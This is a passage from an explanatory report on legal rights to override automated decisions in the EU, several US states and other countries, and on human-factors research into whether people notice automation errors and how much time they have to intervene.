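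A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Software that flags a courier for fraud, for example, cannot suspend her account on its own. If a person decides to suspend her, the platform must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform must then send a detailed written reply within two weeks. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the original decision or, where correction is impossible, offer adequate compensation. The deadline for correcting the suspension can therefore pass before the reply is due, for example if she asks for a review on the tenth day.

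The directive also requires platforms to evaluate how automated decisions affect workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If platforms find a high risk of discrimination, or find that decisions infringed someone's rights, they must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, for example by changing the system or no longer using it. Breaches of the directive's rules on automated management can lead to fines up to the GDPR's highest limit. These protections apply whether or not the worker is legally an employee, but the right to a review excludes some self-employed people whom another EU law already covers as business users.

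Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the same reporting, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement urging governments to act.

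The Commission can take governments that miss a directive's deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for adopting whistleblower rules late. A fine does not help a courier whose account is already suspended, because workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. For now, a courier in Berlin has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR and existing German law.

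## How do laws in the United States and elsewhere write the right to override?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so its rules on human override come mostly from the states and usually cover a single setting, such as hospitals or health insurance. California has been especially active. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill that limits automated dismissals and another that preserves clinicians' independent judgement. The same day, he vetoed a bill that would have protected clinicians from punishment for using that judgement to override software.

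### Automated dismissals in California

SB 947, the law on dismissals, was a second attempt after Newsom vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, in October 2025. He agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers, but National Law Review quotes him as objecting to "overly broad restrictions" and to notification duties that covered "even the most innocuous tools".

From 1 July 2027, SB 947 will prohibit employers from disciplining or firing someone based solely on software output. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a personnel file, a supervisor's review or the employee's work, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new laws. This rule is harder to satisfy by rubber-stamping than one that only requires a human decision, because the employer must also have evidence to support the decision.

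Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, describes a worker whom such a rule might help. Nicolle Pillion answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, a large healthcare company. Her hoarse voice has caused her problems with software that scores her empathy. Under SB 947, a low score alone could not justify disciplining her. A manager who listened to her calls might find that she had been kind. But if the manager relied on a past performance review based on empathy scores, the manager would in effect be checking the software's score against its own earlier scores.

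Employers must look for further evidence before acting against a worker, but not before accepting a score in the worker's favour. This makes sense for a law meant to prevent unjust dismissals, but it will do little to improve the software's overall accuracy.

### Preserving clinicians' judgement

AB 1979, the law on clinical judgement, became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The March 2026 version would have banned AI from any activity that required a licensed professional's judgement, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). The May version would have required health facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on software output, and that a professional exercised independent judgement when approving one, according to a summary by the Medical Board of California (2026). Under the July version, facilities need only take "reasonable steps"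 to ensure that the professional "retains the ability to exercise" that judgement, according to the board's later summary.

If a doctor approved every recommendation without reading it, the hospital would have broken the law under the May wording, because nobody exercised independent judgement. It may have complied under the July wording, since the doctor could have disagreed. The weaker duty is easier to defend because a hospital can give doctors time, training and a working override, but it can't make them use their own judgement.

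The dispute will probably be over which steps are reasonable. A hospital might point to a written policy and an override button, and a nurse with too many patients could reply that she had no time to use either. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and violations count as unprofessional conduct. The professional licensing boards enforce it and can seek injunctions, according to CalMatters.

The rest of AB 1979 is stricter. Facilities may not let AI independently perform clinical functions that require a licence, such as prescribing, or use it to direct unlicensed staff to perform them. It is unclear how much these rules will change practice. When reporters asked whether the law would prohibit anything hospitals currently do with AI, neither the bill's author's office nor the nurses' union gave an example, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language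 account of Mercury News reporting. The state's hospital and medical associations were neutral on the law, and the physicians had dropped their opposition after the bill was narrowed by its author.

Newsom was less willing to require approval of each output. He vetoed SB 903, which would have required licensed professionals to approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and triage in psychotherapy. Opponents complained that clinicians would constantly have to sign off on routine activity, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. Their worry is reasonable because routine approvals can lead to rubber-stamping.

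### The vetoed protection for clinicians who override

The California State Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026) analyses the 23 April version of a bill that would have barred employers from retaliating against workers for overriding clinical software or for relying on it, and let workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. The bill would also have required employers to tell workers that they could override an output when, in their own judgement, the patient's interests, the standard of care or the law called for it.

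The bill also covered lawsuits. Suppose software rates a patient as safe to discharge, a nurse accepts this, and the patient dies. The developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override the software was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the legal link between its product and the death. AB 2575 would have barred companies that developed, modified, selected or deployed the software from using this defence, though the patient's family would still have had to prove the rest of their case. California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026).

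In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the California Nurses Association, a union that co-sponsored the bill, argued that nurses catch errors before they reach patients and that employers want nurses to stay quiet when machines override their decisions. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, said that employers pressured health workers to defer to AI and that the workers risked being blamed if its recommendations failed.

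The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, opposed the bill along with hospitals, health plans, Kaiser Permanente and the state's Chamber of Commerce. Physicians' offices would also have had to comply with it, which may partly explain why doctors and nurses disagreed. In their letter to state senators, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the opponents claimed that the bill would let health workers override software without review or supervision. They also claimed that hospitals could become liable for addressing a clinician's mistake through discipline or peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's work. TechNet, a technology industry group, and two allied groups objected that the April version of the bill could also cover note-taking and scheduling software.

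The hospitals' claim about discipline seems exaggerated. The 23 April version protected workers only from retaliation based "solely" on an override. If a nurse dismissed software's sepsis warning without examining the patient, the hospital could still have disciplined her for failing to examine him, since that is a separate fault. But the word "solely" would also have made the protection easy to evade, because a hospital that wanted to punish a justified override could have cited late paperwork as a second reason.

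Newsom also objected to the word "solely", which he considered an impractical standard of proof, according to Holland & Knight. The 9 April version of the bill did not contain the word. A later amendment added it, which narrowed the bill but also gave Newsom a reason to veto it.

Newsom's other objection was that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. This is a problem because the Commissioner often cannot distinguish punishment for overriding from punishment for bad care without knowing whether the override was good care. Legislators could have a medical or nursing board advise the Commissioner. Newsom's message did not discuss the clause on superseding causes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), so the veto does not show that he opposed it. He praised the bill's aims and urged legislators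 to try again.

Most of the expected cost came from other parts of the bill. The University of California estimated that the April version would cost it about $30 million a year, mainly for obtaining and auditing vendors' data about each system. The state expected the Labor Commissioner's work on retaliation to cost a little over $300,000 a year. A future bill that left out most of the disclosure duties could therefore protect clinicians at modest public expense, but its sponsors would still have to address the governor's objections.

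In a statement carried by Targeted News Service, National Nurses United said the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. But existing employment and professional rules still apply, and AB 1979 may help a little, because a hospital that punished every override would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve independent judgement.

### The federal Right to Override Act

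A Senate bill, S. 2997, the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), would protect clinicians more than AB 2575 does. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the Senate sent it to its health committee the same day. It has not become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the output of clinical decision support. This covers a nurse who rejects a risk score and an insurance employee who approves a treatment that the software would deny. It does not cover switching the system off, so a clinician who thought a tool was dangerous for everyone could only report her concerns.

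The bill would require employers to let professionals override "in a timely manner" whenever the professionals judged it appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, but it sets no specific time limit. The right to override would depend on the clinician's judgement at the time, so an employer could not use hindsight to argue that she had no such right.

Staff would receive training on how the system was developed, its limitations and possible biases, and when and how to override it. Each employer would also need a committee, with at least as many non-managers as managers, that met at least quarterly to review how the employer's policies were working. The employer would have to consider the committee's findings and any feedback about outputs that clinicians frequently had to override. These requirements would give the institution a way to learn from overrides, which a right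 exercised patient by patient does not provide.

The bill restricts the sharing of "override data", meaning any record of whether people followed or departed from the software. Employers could not share such data about an individual or an identifiable group, except to inform a patient about a care decision or in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or another violation of law. The rule could discourage managers from ranking nurses by how often they follow the software, but it might also make it harder to find a doctor who approves everything. The bill leaves unclear whether a manager who views the data privately is "sharing" it. A hospital could still review the software's performance and publish the catch rate for a large department.

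Employers could not punish a clinician for a permitted override, whether by firing, discipline or demotion or by less obvious means such as a worse schedule or a poor evaluation. The Department of Labor could impose fines of up to $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations. Clinicians could also sue, and a court could award between $5,000 and $20,000 in statutory damages for each punishment, on top of other compensation.

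For complaints to the Department, S. 2997 uses the burden of proof from a law protecting aviation whistleblowers. The clinician has to show that the override contributed to the punishment, even if there were other reasons. The employer can then defend itself with clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the override. In the sepsis case, the hospital might show that it disciplines nurses who fail to examine seriously ill patients whether or not software is involved. This standard avoids the problem with "solely", because an employer whose real reason was the override could not escape liability just by adding a complaint about late paperwork.

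However, the Department of Labor might lack medical expertise, just as California's Labor Commissioner does. The hospitals' objection to AB 2575 also applies more strongly to S. 2997, which protects a sincere override even when the clinician's judgement was poor. Patients could still sue, because the bill expressly preserves malpractice and negligence claims. A nurse could keep her job after a disastrous override and still lose in court. Unlike AB 2575, the bill does not stop a software company from blaming a clinician who failed to override.

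### Tests of real review

California's privacy regulator has written a more precise test of human involvement. Its rules cover automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and healthcare, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can stay outside them by having a person who:

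- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This test fills much of the gap that the word "solely" leaves in the GDPR. A recruiter who clicks "reject" beside every low score has the authority to decide differently but has not analysed anything, so the business cannot count her as human involvement. The test also encourages real review, since a business that wants to avoid the rules has to provide it. However, the test does not cover time or protection from retaliation, and an applicant may still find it hard to learn what the recruiter did.

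Colorado's SB 26-189, from 2026, requires human review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". This limit protects small firms from hiring staff for trivial disputes. But companies often automate decisions because having people make them is expensive, and they could cite the same expense to refuse a review. The limit is easier to defend when someone can easily get the decision reversed or go elsewhere than when they are refused a home or job, where an error mostly harms the applicant.

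### Insurance denials

Several states require a clinician to take part when a health insurer decides whether to pay for care. California's SB 1120, signed in 2024, requires a licensed physician or another licensed health professional, not software, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, as BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024) explains. The professional must be competent in the clinical issues involved, and insurers must periodically review the software's performance and outcomes.

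Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any proposed denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Like SB 947, the law requires extra care only before a decision that harms someone. An insurer can still approve treatment automatically, so patients don't have to wait for a doctor to review an approval.

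These laws require a specific kind of professional to make the decision, but they don't say how long a review should take, and insurers' doctors have reportedly spent only seconds on some denials. A doctor employed by the insurer may also hesitate to override a denial of expensive care, because her employer saves money when the denial stands.

### Britain, Canada and US federal agencies

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The phrase rules out a token signature, but the Act does not define it in detail. To judge whether involvement was meaningful, organizations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

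The Act also relaxes the restrictions that Britain inherited from the EU. Organizations may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell those affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most decisions, British law relies on the affected person to ask for an override.

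Canada's federal government requires more human involvement as decisions become more serious. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. At the lower two, where effects are usually brief or reversible, an agency may let software decide alone. At the upper two, the process must define when a person intervenes, and a person must make the final decision. This focuses officials' attention on cases where an error would do the most harm, but it depends on agencies classifying their own systems honestly. The directive also requires staff training and monitoring of outcomes, and covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them.

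American federal agencies follow M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, monitor it afterwards, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of serious harm. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases.

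### The laws compared

Several of these laws require someone to examine the software's performance, but none requires an organization to measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch. Only the two bills that have not become law would specifically protect people who override the software.

| Law or bill | Who may override, and with what competence or authority | Protection for overriding | Proof of review | Measurement of results |
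|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 947 | A person acting for the employer | None specific to overriding | Other evidence that supports the output | None |
| California AB 1979 | A licensed clinician within their scope of practice | None specific to overriding | Reasonable steps to preserve the clinician's ability to judge | None |
| California AB 2575 (vetoed) | A worker providing patient care, within their scope of practice | Yes, and for relying on the output | None | Information about the system, but not about overrides |
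| S. 2997 (federal bill) | A trained health professional within their scope of practice | Yes, with fines and a right to sue | A written policy and quarterly committee reviews | Feedback on outputs that need frequent overrides |
| California privacy rules | Someone who understands the output and can change the decision | None | Analysis of the output and other relevant information | None for reviewers |
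| California SB 1120 | A licensed clinician competent in the issues | None | A clinician's decision on medical necessity | Periodic review of the software's outcomes |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | None | Individual review and independent judgement | None |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A person whose involvement is "meaningful" | None | No fixed test | None |
| Canada's directive | A trained official, required at the upper two impact levels | None | Defined points for intervention and a final human decision | Monitoring of outcomes |
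| US memorandum M-25-21 | Trained agency staff | None | Oversight suited to the use | Testing before use and monitoring afterwards |

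## Do people notice when the system is wrong?

Laws that rely on human override assume that a person with enough training and authority will notice when a system is wrong. Psychologists have tested this since the early 1990s, mostly by having volunteers fly simple flight simulators and making the automation fail. The volunteers missed many failures, including some they could have found by looking at an accurate gauge. But in one of the best-known experiments, people with a faulty aid still made fewer errors overall than people with no aid.

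Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator fails to act on a problem because the automation gave no warning of it. For example, a radiologist might overlook a bleed because the software did not mark it. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, a radiologist might report a bleed that isn't there because the software marked one.

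### Missing the failures of a system that usually works

Complacency is hard to measure directly, because an operator who rarely checks a reliable system may be using her time sensibly. Researchers instead measure how many failures people detect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a PC-based flight simulation. In four 30-minute sessions, the participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves.

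For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine kept changing. Some of the constant routines were poor throughout, so consistent performance may be enough to make people complacent, even if the system is not very good.

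Participants detected failures very efficiently when watching for them was their only task, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Having to steer and manage fuel at the same time made them worse at it. A benefits agency could therefore greatly overestimate how many errors its caseworkers catch at their desks if it tested them in a quiet room, with one file each and no telephone.

Each session lasted only 30 minutes, about the limit Bainbridge gave for sustained attention, so the result for people with a single task does not show that someone whose only job is monitoring would stay alert through a whole shift.

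### Following an aid when an accurate gauge disagrees

People who miss failures when using an automated system might have missed the same events without it, so researchers need a comparison group that does the same task unaided. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes such an experiment with 80 students, which she ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick.

Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. The students used a joystick to stay on a moving target and had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. A student who disagreed with the aid could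 therefore easily check the instruments to see whether it was right.

Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave no warning of six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka does not report the unaided students' score on the six events where the aid was wrong, but it follows from their other scores.

| | Students with the aid | Students without it |
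|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aided students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 3% for unaided students. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

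Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treats this gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design. However, the aided students got five more events right overall, because the aid helped so much on the 88 events it handled correctly. If they had behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would have remained useful until it failed on about 20 of every 100 events. But these totals count a late radio call the same as a missed engine failure, so an airline could still reasonably reject the aid.

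The students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so their errors are hard to blame on blind faith in computers. The aid gave a warning for 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but the students' average guesses were about 81% and 82%. They still followed most of the wrong instructions. Just telling operators that a system makes mistakes, as a provider might do in a manual, may therefore change very little.

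Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This attitude may have caused the errors, or students who had stopped checking may have described the aid this way afterwards. The students did not visibly use the effort they saved for anything else. Those with the aid steered no better than those without it and found the experiment just as difficult.

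The AI Act requires a second person as a safeguard for biometric matches. Skitka tested whether a second person helps in another experiment, in which 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with six silent failures and six wrong instructions. She found no significant difference between pairs and individuals in either kind of error. Across all crews, the averages were 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Teaching students about the two errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

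The AI Act's two checkers make separate decisions, but in each pair of students, one pressed all the buttons while the other helped to monitor the flight and worked through a sheet of multiplication problems. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against the Act's two-person check than against a common office arrangement, in which a busy supervisor is supposed to monitor a colleague's approvals.

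### Attention and expertise

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate subjects, and explained both in terms of attention. On their account, an operator with several tasks gives less attention to the automated one and more to those she does by hand. This is usually harmless. The aircraft drifts off course at once if she neglects the steering, but neglecting the automated gauges has no effect until the automation fails, and by then she may have gone a long time without a reason to look at them.

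Inattention explains omission errors well, and it also explains why people follow wrong instructions without looking at the gauge. It is less obvious why someone would see that the gauge contradicts the instruction and follow the instruction anyway. That person has noticed the conflict but judged it badly. A more prominent gauge would help people who don't look at it, but it might do nothing for someone who has already seen the conflict.

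Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" for a similar reason. It can make several different problems sound like one. Employers tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause. For example, two doctors may overlook the same tumour for different reasons. One misunderstands the software and takes the absence of a mark on a scan as evidence that nothing is there. The other knows that the software misses things but has no time for a second look.

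Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This fits the attention account, because expertise helps a pilot interpret a gauge only if she looks at it.

Experts also follow wrong advice on core professional tasks. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions from a decision-support system. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, although less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. But in a study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Experience may give people both the knowledge to reject bad advice and more years of seeing the automation work. A legal requirement for a "competent" reviewer is useful because such a person could recognize an error,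 but it does not ensure that she will look for one.

### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

If people pay less attention to work that a machine does for them, automating more of the work should make failures harder to handle. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. A system's degree of automation rises as it takes over later stages of a task or leaves the person fewer choices. At a low degree, hospital software might only point out an abnormal reading. At higher degrees, it might offer a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the drug through a pump.

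*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends this idea. Several of them had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, more automation went with better performance while the automation worked (0.51) and worse performance after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Awareness of the situation (−0.29) and, less consistently, workload (−0.24) also fell as automation increased.

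These figures show how consistently the results point in one direction. They don't show how large the effects are, because the researchers ranked conditions only by whether they differed significantly. The evidence on breakdowns comes from nine experiments, and performance was worse with more automation in five of them.

The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only supplied or analysed information with systems that chose an action. The average was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, but the second figure is weak evidence because only two of the experiments measured it. If it held up, it would be important for designers, since it suggests that software should show a doctor what is unusual about a patient and leave the choice of treatment to her.

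Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures with varying amounts of automation. Their awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the effect predicts. More automation did not significantly change their workload or how well they handled failures.

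Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure was in the plant, not in the automation. The automation was a computerized system that guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept working in the failure scenario, when a valve in the plant did not close. A crew with a better guidance system might well handle a broken valve better. To test the lumberjack effect, the researchers would have had to make the guidance system stop working or give wrong advice.

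They have other objections:

- The awareness measure asked operators how important various readings were, but not what the readings currently were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference in how they handled failures.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so the study could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.
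- The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

The first objection matters most for human override. A benefits office needs to know whether caseworkers notice when the software is wrong, and a study in which the software is always right cannot show this. The nuclear study is still useful because it shows that more automation does not necessarily make experienced crews worse at handling faults elsewhere in a plant.

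The meta-analysis has a similar limitation, because its main measure of failure came from complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. Noticing that a system has stopped is much easier than noticing that one of its recommendations is wrong. Where the 18 experiments recorded omission and commission errors, the researchers counted them as signs of poor awareness. Of the eleven experiments that measured awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it improved.

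In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning also argue more generally that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks may be a poor guide to work in a nuclear plant. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, give some support to more automation in complex settings. In their control task, people reported less workload as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal running, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. However, people can be consistent because they all accept the same wrong output, and a disruption is not necessarily a failure of the automation.

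Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. Regulators therefore have little basis for a general rule that systems should do less so that people stay alert. They have better reason to require a test of each system that includes errors in its outputs, before they rely on its operators to catch such errors.

### Checking a language model's answers

Overseeing a language model is harder than overseeing the automation in a flight simulator, because the operator often has no accurate gauge to check. She has to judge an argument, sometimes on a subject where the model outperforms her.

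In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 and 192 people recruited online. They chose difficult questions with two possible answers, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, discussed the question with the model, and then estimated again. Someone who knew nothing could have been right 75% of the time by always accepting the model's answer, so checking was worthwhile only if it led to higher accuracy.

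Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which was meant to stop them from settling too quickly on the one it preferred. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. That is less surprising given that the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so each percentage point of accuracy people lost when it was right canceled three points gained when it was wrong.

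In a second experiment, participants read longer answers from GPT-4 and looked for evidence online. Some also got guidance from the model on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This is a problem for laws that treat extra information as proof of real review. For example, California's rule that a manager must corroborate a dismissal with other evidence works only if the manager is willing to find evidence against the dismissal. A manager who starts out believing the software may read an ambiguous personnel file as confirmation.

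An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues gave more encouraging results. People who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone, and the researchers suggested that questioning the model closely had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a simpler possible explanation. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. On factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They may have talked longer because the questions were harder, so this doesn't show that the conversations misled them.

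If that explanation is correct, people catch errors mainly when they have information the model lacks, like the doctor who knows her patient refuses transfusions. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. A caseworker will still know what a claimant told her that morning, but fewer and fewer reviewers will know enough to find a model's errors about medicine or law in general.

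Discrimination is even harder to notice, because it may not show in any single case. Suppose software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women. A recruiter who checks one rejected woman's application may find that she was qualified, but he can't infer bias from that alone, since the software also rejects qualified men. He could correct every wrong rejection he saw and still not know that the software treats women worse, because he would have to compare many applications to see the difference. Someone with access to all the results has to look for the pattern, and the law has to make that person responsible for acting on it.

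### What laboratory experiments cannot show

The failure rates in these experiments are often much higher than in real work. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, and GPT-4 was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Researchers use high rates because experiments with rare failures would take too long. Skitka's students dealt with 100 events in about 67 minutes. If the aid had given a wrong instruction once in every 1,000 events, each student would have needed about 67 hours to see six wrong instructions.

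Experiments with frequent failures probably overstate how well people catch rare ones. One reason is that checking is unrewarding when errors are rare. Suppose each output takes a minute to check. If 12% are wrong, a reviewer comes across an error about every eight minutes. If 0.1% are wrong, she comes across one after nearly 17 hours of checking, on average, and may stop long before then.

The other reason applies even to a reviewer who never stops looking. Signal detection theory can show how large the effect might be. Imagine a reviewer who, if right and wrong outputs were equally common, would catch 84% of the wrong ones and needlessly override 16% of the right ones. She knows how often the system is wrong and considers a miss and a needless override equally bad. Under the theory's standard assumptions, she minimizes her errors by catching these shares of the wrong outputs:

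| Share of outputs that are wrong | Her catch rate |
|---|---|
| 12% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | Under 1% |

The radiologist can tell right from wrong outputs equally well in every row, but like the benefits caseworker, she needs stronger evidence to override when errors are rarer. If missing an error were 100 times as bad as overriding needlessly, she should catch about 44% of the errors even in the last row. A hospital could ask its radiologists to be that suspicious, but it would have to pay for the time they spent on needless second looks.

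Short sessions probably also make people look better at noticing errors. A student who has used an aid for an hour has had little time to get used to it, while a caseworker may have seen the same software be right for years. A participant who catches one planted error may also suspect there will be others.

The low stakes probably work in the opposite direction. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and nobody was hurt when they missed a gauge. A pilot has much stronger reasons to check, since her own life depends on it. A caseworker's position is closer to the student's, because a wrong decision harms the claimant and the caseworker may never hear about it.

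## How much time do safety rules give a person to step in, and is it enough?

An operator who notices that a system is wrong still needs time to decide what to do and then do it. Safety rules allow from about 30 minutes in a nuclear control room to a few seconds in a cockpit. These figures serve different purposes. Nuclear regulators want a plant that stays safe while its operators think. Aircraft designers have assumed that pilots will react within a certain time, and have used that assumption to decide how much protection an aircraft needs. People can die if the aviation figure is shorter than pilots need, whereas a nuclear figure longer than operators need gives the plant a bigger water tank than necessary.

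### Half an hour in which nobody has to act

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets out a 30-minute rule. When a fault develops quickly, safety systems should start automatically, and the plant should then stay safe for about 30 minutes even if the operators do nothing. Engineers say that operators get no "credit" in the safety analysis for anything they might do during this period. An emergency cooling system, for example, needs enough water to last half an hour without anyone opening another valve.

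During the half hour, operators may still start a safety system before the automatic signal does, or try to restore one that has failed. But the design should stop them from switching off a safety system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. The operators at Three Mile Island made this kind of mistake when they cut back the emergency cooling.

The 30-minute figure is based on the idea that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms they don't yet understand. The rule limits the effect of those mistakes by requiring designers to build systems that can cope alone. The guide acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, but a rough figure is good enough for this purpose if it is generous.

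Regulators also differ on when to start counting the time. Western European guidance counts from the moment the fault occurs, while ONR counts from the moment the control room receives an indication of it. International guidance suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. ONR accepts much shorter times for some simple jobs, such as stopping a crane when an alarm sounds, because the driver is already at the controls and stopping is always the right response.

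The 30-minute rule applies to the faults a plant is designed to withstand. For more severe accidents, analysts use their best estimate of what operators can do, and ONR tells inspectors to treat claims of early action with considerable caution. Owners of older plants may also depart from the rule if they can justify it. Even for actions needed after the first 30 minutes, the owner has to show that operators have enough time.

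### Calculating the time for each action

American engineers developed a more detailed method in a standard now called ANSI/ANS-58.8. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) describes an early draft. The designer first calculates how long a fault would take to push the plant past a design limit, then subtracts the delay before the first alarm and the time the equipment needs to take effect. The remainder is the time available to the operators.

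The draft reserved the first 5 minutes of that time for automatic systems after fairly common faults, the first 10 after infrequent ones and the first 20 after the most severe. It then allowed at least 45 seconds for each manual step, including a check that the step had worked. If the steps did not fit in the remaining time, the designer had to automate the action.

Suppose an infrequent fault would breach a limit after 20 minutes, the alarm sounds after one minute, and the pumps need three minutes to take effect. The operators then have 16 minutes. The first 10 are reserved, and the other six are enough for eight steps of 45 seconds each, so a procedure with nine steps would fail the test.

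Beare and colleagues compared the draft with the performance of 24 crews from three power companies, who dealt with ten simulated malfunctions. They estimated the time within which 95% of crews would take the first correct action. Some of their results were:

| Malfunction | Time reserved in the draft | Time within which 95% of crews would act |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine trip | 5 minutes | 54 seconds |
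| Condenser tube leak | 5 minutes | 5 minutes 22 seconds |
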